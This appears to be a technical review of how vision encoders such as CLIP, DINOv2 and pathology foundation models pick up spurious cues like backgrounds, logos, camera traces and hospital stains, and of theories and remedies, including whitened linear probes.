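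Suppose again that bird and background agree 95% of the time. Images captioned "waterbird" then have nearly the same mix of birds and backgrounds as images captioned "water background". In the solution to the contrastive objective, the text encoder gives both captions the same embedding, so the model makes the same prediction whether it is classifying the bird or the background. The image encoder mixes the bird and background features, and gives the background more weight if the bird feature varies a lot. Zero-shot classification of the bird is then less accurate than random guessing on the worst group, while classification of the background is accurate on every group.

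The error arises because the best solution for this loss relies on the background, not because there are too few rare examples. Even unlimited data would not fix it if bird and background stayed as strongly correlated, but data with a weaker correlation would change the solution. The theory is consistent with the small effect of extra LAION data on CounterAnimal results.

The identical text embeddings depend on restrictive assumptions. No caption in this model describes both the bird and the background, as "a duck on a lawn" would. The main theorem also limits embeddings to two dimensions. In the more general solution in the appendix, the embeddings of "waterbird" and "water background" differ in the additional dimensions. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so they can represent the two descriptions differently.

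### Simplicity bias

These theories explain how a background can become part of the link between images and words, but they use linear encoders. Deep networks also tend to rely more on features that are easy to learn or large in scale, which is known as simplicity bias. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Shah and colleagues (2020), among others, which found that networks rely more on features with a simple linear relation to the label than on those that require more complicated processing. A pond may be easier to learn than a duck because a patch of blue is simpler to detect than an outline that changes with the bird's pose.

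Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with a core feature and a shortcut feature, and enlarged the shortcut to change its availability. They then compared each network's use of the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier.

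In one experiment, the core feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues found the same bias in simple images of a circle and a square, where each shape's colour indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable cue. They suggest this could explain why image models use backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

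*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available to a network as its correlation with the true label increased. A background that almost always accompanies an animal may therefore be both a better predictor and easier to learn.

Hermann and colleagues found little or no such bias in linear networks, whereas the linear model of Wang and colleagues does show it, because the two use different losses. A supervised linear classifier can compensate for a feature that is twice as large by halving its weight. The simplified contrastive loss in Wang and colleagues' model gives a larger feature a larger weight, because it sets each weight equal to a covariance that grows with the feature. Part of the effect of feature size in the CounterAnimal theorem therefore comes from the simplified loss.

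Real CLIP models use nonlinear networks, which could favour large backgrounds for the reasons Hermann and colleagues describe. But they trained their networks on labels rather than captions, so their results are only indirect evidence about contrastive pre-training.

### Detailed captions

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues had earlier used almost the same linear model to argue that contrastive training makes CLIP more robust (*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, 2023). In their version, the background feature is the same size as the object feature, and the captions describe how the object looks.

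The argument starts with images of the same class. Suppose a batch contains two images of cows on grass, captioned "a shaggy brown cow" and "a black and white calf". The grass does not help match the images to their captions, so the model has to use the cows' appearance. In the linear model, variation in the object's appearance adds σ² to the object's weight. In supervised classification, both images have the label "cow", so this variation only makes the cow harder to learn than the uniformly green grass.

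Xue and colleagues calculate accuracy for σ² = 1 and a nearly perfect correlation between object and background in training. When this correlation does not hold in the test data, a supervised classifier is at most 67% accurate overall and at most 33% on images with the wrong background. The contrastive model is at least 81% accurate overall and at least 69% on those images. No classifier could exceed 85% overall, because some objects look too much like the other class.

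Captions can also help by describing objects that belong to other classes. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, so a supervised classifier may treat green as part of what makes a tree. But if the caption of a wolf picture mentions bare trees in the background, the picture strengthens the link between the word "tree" and trees, but not between the word and green. A supervised classifier trained on the same picture with only the label "wolf" learns nothing about trees from it.

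With enough such captions, even a very strong spurious feature does no harm in their model. In one example, the spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, and features of other classes appear at a third of their strength. A supervised classifier is then at most 60% accurate. By their formula, a contrastive model reaches 100% if there are more than 3,584 classes and the captions describe everything. With 10,000 classes, it reaches 100% as long as the captions mention each additional feature more than about 36% of the time. Below that level, its accuracy is at most 50%.

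Xue and colleagues used images of handwritten digits on red and blue backgrounds to test how captions affect robustness. The contrastive model was more robust than a supervised one when the captions specified the exact digit instead of only a broad class such as "0 to 4". Specifying the exact shade of the background made almost no difference, as their theory predicts. This may help explain the ColoredCOCO results, since those captions named the colour of the background but did not describe how individual objects looked.

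They also trained models on two collections of captioned photographs and tested them on six variants of ImageNet. Robustness fell when they replaced the captions with class labels and, in a separate experiment, when they changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted images with captions from the same class. This evidence is weaker than the theory suggests. The contrastive models were about as accurate as the supervised ones on the shifted data but less accurate on the original data, so their advantage was in effective robustness. The ImageNet variants also do not systematically pair objects with misleading backgrounds.

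The results on captions also differ from those of Fang and colleagues, who found that adding Flickr titles, descriptions and tags to ImageNet photographs did not improve robustness. Such text may contain too little detail about an object's appearance to provide the benefit that Xue and colleagues describe.

### The assumptions that decide between the theories

In the linear model with two features, a typical object on the wrong background gets the right answer if

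1 + πσ² > μ²(2p − 1),

where π is the share of captions that describe the variation in the object's appearance. The left side is the weight on the object, and the right side is the pull of the background. The table uses this model to calculate accuracy on images whose background disagrees with the label, assuming that the background feature itself has no random variation.

| Background size μ | Agreement p | Object variance σ² | Captions describe the variation | Accuracy on wrong backgrounds |
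|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.25 | Always | 71% |
| 1 | 95% | 0.25 | Never | 58% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.25 | Always | Below 0.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 4 | Always | 56% |
| 2 | 95% | 4 | Never | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.25 | Always | 76% |

A classifier that used only the object would be 98% accurate with an object variance of 0.25 and 69% accurate with a variance of 4. Wang and colleagues and Xue and colleagues reach opposite conclusions mainly because they assume different background sizes. Detailed captions can compensate for a large background only if the object's appearance varies a great deal. Weakening the correlation between object and background is more effective in this example, but it has to be weakened a lot. With a background of size 2 and an object variance of 0.25, a typical bird on the wrong background is classified correctly only if bird and background agree less than about 66% of the time.

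The disagreement between Xue and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues has more to do with what the captions describe. If captions describe how each object looks, variation in its appearance helps the model match images with captions, and the model gives the object more weight. If captions name only the class, the same variation is noise, and in Setlur and colleagues' model it shifts weight towards the background. Web captions include both kinds, so the balance probably differs between classes.

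Real CLIP models provide some support for the more optimistic theory. Xue and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on zero-shot classification, because a linear classifier trained on labels brings back the weaknesses of supervised learning. Dreyer and colleagues similarly found that zero-shot CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers are. They also found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling true images of a class from misleading ones.

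None of these theories of contrastive training explains the effect of model size. In the linear model, once the embedding has room for both features, a larger encoder learns the same weights. A larger nonlinear encoder may extract the object more reliably from difficult images, so the background would contribute less.

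## Other cues that encoders pick up: text, people, camera settings and hospital

CLIP's loss rewards any image feature that helps match an image to its caption. Besides backgrounds, these features can include writing, faces and even traces of the camera. Encoders trained on images without captions also pick up cues that are irrelevant to their users' tasks, though not always the same ones.

### Splitting a similarity score

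*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for such cues by examining which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle signals from its owner. The journal version is titled *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

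Their method, BiLRP, starts from the dot product of two embeddings, y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′), where Φ is the encoder. It works backwards through the network and divides this score among pairs of neurons, one from each image:

Rⱼⱼ′ = Σₖₖ′ [ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ / Σⱼⱼ′ zⱼₖ zⱼ′ₖ′ ] Rₖₖ′.

Here Rₖₖ′ is the share of the score assigned to neurons k and k′ in one layer, and zⱼₖ is what neuron j in the layer below contributes to neuron k. Each pair in the lower layer receives a share in proportion to the product of its contributions. At the pixels, the method adds up the shares within small patches and draws lines between the patches that contribute most.

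For example, suppose an embedding is a single number equal to the strength of the truck in the picture plus twice the strength of a logo. Two images both have a logo of strength 1, but the truck has strength 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so their embeddings are 3 and 2.5. Their similarity is the product, 7.5, of which 0.5 comes from pairing truck with truck, 4 from logo with logo, and 3 from truck with logo. The model correctly treats the two trucks as similar, but mostly because of the logo.

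### Chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on radiology images and their captions. They fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, imitating the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce. All 342 positive scans and 193 negative ones came from a GitHub collection that draws on many sources. Another 2,597 negative scans came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated the pandemic.

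The classifier's class-balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on positive and negative scans, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every NIH scan in the test set but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative GitHub scans. BiLRP showed that the similarity between positive scans came largely from text-like annotations on the images. The classifier also treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans had different markings from the NIH scans, so they lacked the cue that the classifier associated with a negative result.

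The test set contained only 25 negative GitHub scans, so the 40% represents ten errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Of the negative training scans, 94% came from the NIH. Any encoder that reveals a scan's source could lead a classifier trained on such data to rely on that source, and Kauffmann and colleagues did not test another encoder on the X-rays. The experiment shows how the annotations caused this classifier's errors, but not how much PubMedCLIP's pre-training contributed.

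### Logos and people

Kauffmann and colleagues did compare encoders in their experiments with ordinary photographs. They fitted linear classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish in ImageNet images. The four encoders, all with a ResNet-50 architecture, were CLIP, a standard supervised network, and two trained without captions, SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

Some of ImageNet's garbage truck images have a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Using BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity scores for garbage trucks relied on this tag, while SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' scores relied on the truck itself. They then inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck test images. They also compared fish pictures with and without people, reweighting those with people to make the classes more even.

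| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, all pictures | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other encoders' by less than one. With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were trucks that it called garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. All four classifiers were trained on the same labelled pictures, so they had the same chance to learn the link between logo and class, but the link did much harm only with CLIP's embeddings. Removing the five feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer of CLIP raised accuracy on the logo pictures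 to 85.0% and left accuracy on the originals at 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered both figures to 81.2%.

Encoding writing is particularly useful in CLIP's training, because words in a picture can also appear in its caption. An encoder that recognises the word "taxi" on a car can match the image to a caption about a taxi without recognising the car. In zero-shot classification, a printed word may then raise the score of the class it names. The copyright tag works differently, since it does not name a kind of truck. The linear classifier learned from ImageNet's labels to associate the tag with garbage trucks.

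Anglers often pose with their catch in the fish pictures. BiLRP showed that, for all three pre-trained encoders, the similarity between such pictures came mainly from the people. CLIP's similarity scores depended especially on faces, which can help to match a picture with its caption.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins use no captions. They make two versions of each photograph by cropping it at random and changing its colours, then train the encoder to give both versions similar embeddings. A large person in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both crops, so recognising the person is enough to match them. Representing the fish as well would do little to reduce the training loss.

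The same mechanism would explain why these encoders disregard the logo. If every crop had half the photograph's width and half its height, all crops would include the centre, but only 1% would include a point 5% of the way in from the left and bottom edges. Two independent crops would both include that point only once in 10,000 times. Real crops vary in size, so the difference is less extreme, but cropping still favours the middle of the photograph.

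The accuracies on fish are weaker evidence than those on trucks. SimCLR did about equally well with and without people, and CLIP did slightly better with them. Only Barlow Twins was clearly worse on pictures with people. The kinds of errors are stronger evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified a fish, they chose one of the six classes that most often include people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

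Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the training method than from the data. The different responses to the logo and the role of cropping support this conclusion, but the methods also use different data. The best test of the data's role is to keep the method fixed and change only the correlations in the training images.

### Traces of the camera and the file

A digital photograph carries barely visible traces of the camera, its settings, and later processing such as resizing and JPEG compression. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 frozen encoders preserve these traces by fitting linear classifiers to predict them.

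To test whether encoders pick up image processing, Ramos and colleagues recompressed ImageNet pictures with one of six mild JPEG settings. The best image-text encoders identified the setting more than 80% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Camera settings are harder to test because they correlate with the subject of the photograph. For example, a classifier might identify a long lens by recognising a distant bird. They therefore masked the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a thin frame, and used different photographers for training and testing. All the image-text encoders still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, against 11% for guessing among nine manufacturers.

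To test whether the traces affect recognition, they photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find the other picture of the same subject in a collection. This was harder when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, because those pictures shared the query's traces and the correct match did not. For some encoders, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%. Image-text encoders were again the most affected.

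The traces did much less damage under ordinary conditions. When Ramos and colleagues assigned JPEG settings to the labelled pictures at random, classification was typically only slightly worse than when all pictures had the same setting. As with backgrounds, the harm depends on how the cue correlates with the classes.

### Encoding a cue and acting on it

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, investigated where this sensitivity comes from. They used three measures:

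- *Metadata prediction* is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts a camera or processing setting from the embedding. It shows whether the encoder preserves the cue.
- *Semantic prediction* is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on ImageNet's classes. It labels an image by the most similar labelled images.
- *Semantic prediction distraction* measures how much the cue changes the answers.

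The distraction measure for processing compares two arrangements of the same data. In one, the labelled images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all other classes have a different one. In the other, the wrong classes share the test image's setting and the correct class does not. The measure is the difference in accuracy:

distraction = |A(correct class shares the setting) − A(wrong classes share the setting)|.

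For cameras, it is the difference between the two conditions in the smartphone experiment.

An encoder can score high on metadata prediction and low on distraction. Suppose an embedding has one number that is +10 or −10 depending on the class, and another that is +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the JPEG setting. A linear classifier can identify the setting perfectly from the second number. But an image's nearest neighbours always belong to its own class, so the setting never changes the predicted class. Distraction is therefore the better guide to harm, although it describes an extreme arrangement and does not estimate the error rate in normal use.

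### Strengthening the correlation

Stojnić and colleagues suspected that encoders preserve these traces because camera and file settings correlate with content in the training data. They measured the correlation with Cramér's V,

V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))),

where n is the number of images, r and c are the numbers of classes and settings, and χ² measures how far the observed counts depart from those expected if class and setting were independent. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one.

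For JPEG settings, V was only 0.047 in standard ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version preserved more information about the settings, and the settings interfered more with their performance. But the two versions also differ in size and in their classes, so this comparison is weak evidence about the cause.

Stojnić and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset. V roughly equals the chosen share, so they could vary the correlation between class and JPEG setting from 0 to 1 without changing what the pictures show.

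When JPEG settings were uncorrelated with the classes, the network's embeddings contained almost no information about them, less than those of a network trained on the original ImageNet. As the correlation grew, the metadata became easier to predict from the embeddings, and distraction increased. The embeddings also contained more information about resizing and the camera, although only JPEG settings were correlated with the classes. This suggests the network had learned to preserve fine pixel detail in general.

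Strong correlations between JPEG setting and class lowered accuracy on ordinary test images but raised it on test images with the same correlation. A developer who drew training and test data from the same source would therefore mistake the shortcut for an improvement.

In every version of the network, the early layers captured the JPEG setting. This information faded in the deeper layers of the network trained on the original ImageNet, but continued to grow in those of a network trained with a strong correlation.

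The same team then studied captions in Re-LAION-2B, a public web collection in which about 40 million images still carry data about the camera. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found clear links between topic and camera data. Pictures of football, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with correlations between topic and camera data of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396, and trained encoders on them with CLIP's loss.

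The strongest correlation consistently produced the most distraction by camera type and the lowest accuracy on ImageNet's classes. Its effect on how well a linear classifier could identify the camera settings was less clear.

These experiments show that correlations in the data can make an encoder sensitive to a cue whether it is trained on labels or captions. They complement Kauffmann and colleagues' account, because the training method still determines which correlations are useful.

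### Augmentations and an adversarial layer

DINOv2, Meta's second-generation image-only encoder, is among the encoders least affected by camera and file traces. Its training uses augmentations, which randomly change images by shifting their colours, blurring them or converting them to grey. JPEG compression leaves traces in fine detail and colour. Blurring removes much of the detail, and conversion to grey removes the colour. DINOv2 also learns by matching different views of the same image, and when each view has its own random changes, the remaining traces give little help in matching them.

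Ramos and colleagues had already found that adding these augmentations to CLIP's training greatly reduced its sensitivity to processing. But some SigLIP models trained without strong augmentations also encode less information about JPEG settings than CLIP does, so augmentations are only part of the explanation.

For encoders that are already trained, Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer f that transforms the embedding. They train it against a linear classifier h, which tries to identify the JPEG setting from the transformed embedding. The two take turns. While f is fixed, h learns to predict the setting. Then h is fixed, and f changes to minimise

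L = −(α/N) Σᵢ log σ(f(xᵢ) · xᵢ/τ) − (β/N²) Σᵢⱼ log(1 − σ(f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)/τ)) + (γ/N) Σᵢ KL(u ‖ h(f(xᵢ))).

Here xᵢ is an original embedding, N is the number of images, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ is a temperature, and α, β and γ set the weights of the three terms. The α term keeps the new embedding close to the old one. The β term sums over pairs of different images with the same JPEG setting and pushes their embeddings apart. The γ term is smallest when h gives every setting the same probability, as in the uniform distribution u.

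The table shows the effect of both methods on a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet.

| Method | JPEG setting predicted | Camera maker predicted | ImageNet class predicted | JPEG distraction (points) | Camera distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 23.8% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| With added augmentations | 30.7% | 21.4% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| With the linear layer | 31.2% | 19.4% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
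| With both | 24.7% | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The linear layer reduced JPEG distraction by 70%, but a classifier could still identify the JPEG setting from the embedding almost twice as often as by guessing. A cue can therefore lose most of its influence while remaining in the embedding. The layer also reduced sensitivity to the camera, even though it was trained using only JPEG settings.

The added augmentations also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R. Part of this gain may be unrelated to camera traces, since training on grey images also helps with black-and-white sketches. The linear layer avoids this confound because it leaves the encoder unchanged. It improved accuracy on shifted test sets for many encoders, especially the most sensitive ones, but sometimes lowered it for DINOv2.

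Removing the traces is not always desirable. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at detecting AI-generated images, a task where fine pixel detail is useful.

### Hospital signatures in pathology

In medicine, such technical traces can affect a diagnosis. Pathologists cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and examine them under a microscope or as digital scans. Each laboratory has its own procedures, stains and scanners, so its images have a recognisable look. Pathology foundation models turn small patches of these scans into embeddings, and developers build cancer classifiers on those embeddings.

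de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 patches showing five types of cancer from five medical centres. For each patch, they examined the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre,

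with both counts summed over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. For Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74, a linear classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

They also traced the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier to the neighbouring patches that caused them. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so if the centre had no influence, 20% of these misleading neighbours should come from the test patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

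*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended this work into a benchmark, PathoROB, with 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of its authors work, the hospital could be predicted from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

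PathoROB's version of the robustness index counts only neighbours that show the same tissue from another hospital or different tissue from the same hospital. The score is the share of these neighbours that show the same tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and that models trained on more data tended to score higher.

In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out that this index ignores any patch with neither kind of neighbour nearby. On Camelyon, a collection of tumour and normal tissue from lymph nodes, only 10–46% of patches counted towards a model's score. Their alternative finds the five nearest patches of each kind, however far away, and compares the two average distances. This margin is positive if the same tissue from another hospital is closer, and negative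 if different tissue from the same hospital is closer.

The table shows five of the encoders they tested on Camelyon. DINOv2-B, trained on everyday photographs, served as a control.

| Encoder | Tumour or normal predicted | Hospital predicted | Median margin | Patches with no positive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
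| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L distinguish tumour from normal tissue equally well, yet almost every patch in Hibou-L's embedding is closer to the other tissue type from its own hospital than to the same type from another hospital. Hibou-L can still be accurate because a patch's nearest neighbours usually share both its tissue type and its hospital. But if a hospital supplied only tumours for training, a patch of normal tissue from there has no matching example from its own hospital, and its nearest neighbours may all be tumours. Grisi and colleagues found that linear classifiers built on encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy when they could use the hospital as a shortcut.

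These results also show that encoders can pick up such cues without captions. Most pathology encoders learn from images alone, and the stain can help them match two crops of one patch because both crops share it. BIFOLD reports that models trained on images with text were among the most robust in PathoROB, whereas image-text models were the most sensitive to camera traces. One possible reason is that pathology captions describe the tissue and rarely include details that correlate with a particular laboratory's stain.

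The effect on diagnosis varies with the data. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, which tested seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour, reports that even the best lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Some of the harm may not show up in accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. The models ranked patients by risk about equally well on each scanner, but the probabilities they gave shifted, so a fixed threshold for treatment could select different patients.

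Developers can reduce the hospital's influence by changing the encoder. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that its training method raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other tasks. But in the soft tissue study, adding a few slides from other institutions to the classifier's training data removed much of the accuracy gap without changing the encoder.

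## How a classifier on top of the encoder chooses between object and background

The tumour classifiers could improve without a new encoder because the embeddings already held much of the information they needed. The same is true of many classifiers that rely on the background. The embedding usually encodes both the object and its surroundings, and the classifier's weights determine which affects the prediction more.

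### Object and background in one embedding

Zaazou and Thomas tested whether the embedding of a scene is close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts. They combined random objects from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with random backgrounds from Places365, a collection of scenes, to make 300,000 composite pictures. An encoder produced embeddings of the object (v_a), the background (v_b) and the composite (v_ab), all scaled to length 1. The additivity score is

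S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b).

With ViT-B/16 encoders, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 on average, CLIP 0.82 and DINOv2 0.66. Networks trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72 to 0.75. Zaazou and Thomas conclude that SigLIP 2 and CLIP strongly encode the background as a separate component, which may explain their errors.

The score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because an encoder that ignored the background completely could also score highly. Such an encoder would have v_ab = v_a and a score of √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine similarity between v_a and v_b. This score is 0.71 when the two embeddings are perpendicular and 0.82, the same as CLIP's, when c is 0.35. Embeddings of unrelated photographs often have a similarity well above zero, because they occupy a narrow cone of the embedding space. A high score can therefore reflect this general similarity. DINOv2's lower score also doesn't show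 that it discards the background, since it may combine object and background in a way that is not a simple sum.

Setlur and colleagues used CLIP embeddings of Waterbirds pictures to identify the background with at least 90% accuracy in every group. A linear classifier trained to do well on every group identified the type of bird with at least 93% accuracy. CLIP's embeddings therefore contain both the background and the type of bird in a form that a linear classifier can use.

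### Asking CLIP about the bird and the background

Setlur and colleagues obtained the first of these results by changing only the class descriptions given to CLIP. The descriptions covered the bird, the background or both, and one version added an instruction to ignore the background.

| What the descriptions ask for | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 91.97% | 59.38% |
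| Type of bird, ignoring the background | 92.58% | 61.37% |
| Type of bird and background together | 88.15% | 57.38% |
| Background | 96.33% | 90.55% |

In photos of birds, CLIP is much better at identifying the background than the bird, as a theory of contrastive pre-training predicts. An instruction to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy by only 2 points.

One likely reason is that CLIP has no step that carries out instructions. For an image embedding u and text embeddings t₁ and t₂, the zero-shot choice between two classes depends only on the sign of u · (t₁ − t₂). If the words "ignore the background" add the same vector to both text embeddings, that vector cancels out in the subtraction. Zaazou and Thomas found that text encoders are also roughly additive, which supports this explanation. But the explanation is incomplete, because the equivalent instruction raised worst-group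 accuracy from 77.69% to 86.73% on CelebA, where Setlur and colleagues classified gender and treated hair colour as the spurious feature.

Naming the unusual combinations of object and background helps some models more than others. Zhang and Ré, in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), tried descriptions such as "a waterbird on a land background". Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.6% to 55.9% for a CLIP ResNet-50, but only from 25.7% to 27.4% for the larger ViT-L/14.

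Setlur and colleagues also compared CLIP models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. Larger models and more data narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy when the task was to name the background, but not when it was to name the bird. They also improved the best achievable linear probe, which was fitted with labelled data to maximise worst-group accuracy. Scale therefore improved the information in the embedding, but not how well that information was used in classification with the class descriptions. On CounterAnimal, however, larger CLIP models lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds. The wording of the Waterbirds class names may explain part of this difference, since it could cause errors in models of every size.

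More specific names help but do not remove the influence of the background. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used two CLIP models and SigLIP to compare Waterbirds pictures with the names of 200 bird species, then pooled the scores into the two classes. The margin, or difference between the two class scores, depended on whether the bird and background matched, and it shifted when they put the same bird on a different background.

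This matters when a system uses the margin as a measure of confidence and leaves uncertain cases to a person. Sahoo and colleagues set a threshold at which the models would answer for about 80% of images. At that threshold, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the least-covered group than for images overall. Using the higher of the two class scores instead of the margin reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised the error rate among the answered images by about 2 points. On NICO++, a collection of everyday objects in six contexts, the same change raised the error rate in the worst context by 5 to 7 points, so it is not a general remedy.

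### Why a linear probe favours large features

A linear probe learns its weights from labelled images, so it doesn't depend on the wording of a description. But it has its own bias, which *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives from how developers train the probe.

Let xᵢ be the embedding of image i, centred so that the average embedding is zero, and let the label yᵢ be +1 or −1. Training usually minimises the average error plus a penalty on ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights. If some set of weights classifies every training image correctly and the penalty is very small, the result points in the same direction as the max-margin classifier:

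minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

The classifier therefore has to use the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

The next step is to express the weights in terms of the directions in which the embeddings vary. The covariance matrix of the embeddings has perpendicular directions uₖ, each with a variance λₖ. Define

zₖ = (uₖ · x)/√λₖ and vₖ = √λₖ (uₖ · w).

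Here zₖ is an image's position along direction k, measured in standard deviations, and vₖ is how much the score changes when the image moves by one standard deviation. The score is still the same, because w · x = Σ vₖzₖ, but the quantity to minimise becomes

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Each direction thus adds the square of its coefficient, divided by its variance, to the penalty. If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the object direction a variance of 1, the same coefficient adds one twenty-fifth as much for the background as for the object. Holstege and colleagues show that the same expression appears when the penalty is not small, so the bias also affects probes that do not classify every training image correctly.

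Being able to use the background with small weights would not by itself make a classifier fail on counterexamples, which are images whose background suggests the wrong class. If the embedding contained only the object and the background, the classifier would have to rely on the object to get the training counterexamples right. But real embeddings have hundreds of other numbers, and a classifier can use accidental patterns in them to memorise a few counterexamples instead of relying on the object.

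A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a classifier can need smaller weights to use the background and memorise the exceptions than to use the object. Let the object feature be ±1 and the background feature ±5, and let 50 training images be counterexamples, whose background points to the wrong class. Each image also has its own noise pattern with a squared length of 400, nearly perpendicular to the others. Using only the object to give every image a score of 1 or −1 takes a squared weight norm of 1. Using only the background takes 0.04, but gives the counterexamples a score of 1 for the wrong class. The classifier can correct them by using their noise patterns to shift each score by 2, which adds 2²/400 = 0.01 per image, or 0.5 in all. The total is 0.54, compared with 1 for the object.

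A mixture has an even lower total penalty, about 0.35 if the object contributes 0.35 to the score and the background 0.65. This classifier gets every training image right, but its memorised patterns do not help with a new counterexample, which gets an average score of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and is usually misclassified.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the advantage of large features by replacing each embedding x with the values zₖ before fitting the probe. Every direction then has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so coefficients of the same size incur the same penalty. Whitening requires no group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature.

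Standardisation, which is more common than whitening, gives each number in the embedding a variance of 1 but doesn't remove the correlations between them. If 100 numbers all rise and fall with the amount of water in the picture, their shared direction still has a variance of 100 after standardisation. Whitening, however, can greatly magnify directions that are almost entirely noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

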